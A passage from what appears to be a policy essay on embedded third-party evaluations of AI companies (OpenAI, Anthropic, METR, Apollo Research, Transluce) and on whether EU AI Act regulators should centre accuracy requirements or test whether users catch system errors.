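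OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a narrower scheme with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months and had the right to explain publicly what limits it faced. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

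In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

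Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also objects to Anthropic's scheme, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the companies' staff, some of whom work in the same research centre, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has published its disagreement with Anthropic, which suggests that closeness hasn't silenced it, but the objection about access remains. A law could address that objection by giving evaluators a right of entry and letting a regulator appoint them and see whatever the company redacts.

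Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. This would make it harder for a company to pass by steering evaluators towards harmless topics.

The METR assessment took about half a year of one person's working time, which a small company selling a recruitment tool couldn't easily support. Unannounced inspections would suit such companies better. The assessments announced so far also mostly concern dangerous model behaviour, so they are unlikely to show whether ordinary users can tell good answers from bad ones.

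### The case for keeping accuracy central

A regulator could accept that accuracy is incomplete and still concentrate on it. Anyone with the same system and test data can repeat an accuracy test, but a user test's result depends partly on who takes part. Accuracy requirements are also easier to enforce. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that breaches of the high-risk requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million, and a company facing such a fine will contest any vague duty.

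Accuracy also prevents harm directly, because an error that a system never makes can't hurt anyone, even if its users are careless. A duty to "support appropriate reliance" might lead companies to produce only a training video and a signed form. These may protect nobody, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones can.

These are good reasons to keep a minimum level of accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is enough. Scores are comparable only if providers use the same metrics and similar data, which the AI Act doesn't require. If the coming standard deals mainly with procedure, the accuracy duty could become box-ticking too. Regulators can avoid this by requiring results instead of documents, and the share of errors that users catch is a result, as accuracy is. It is less precise than accuracy, but regulators can allow for that by acting only when a tool clearly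 fails.

The argument for accuracy is strongest when a system acts without human review, because there is no reviewer whose reliance on the system needs testing. It weakens most when a provider justifies a system's errors by saying that a person will catch them, because an accuracy test does not cover that safeguard.
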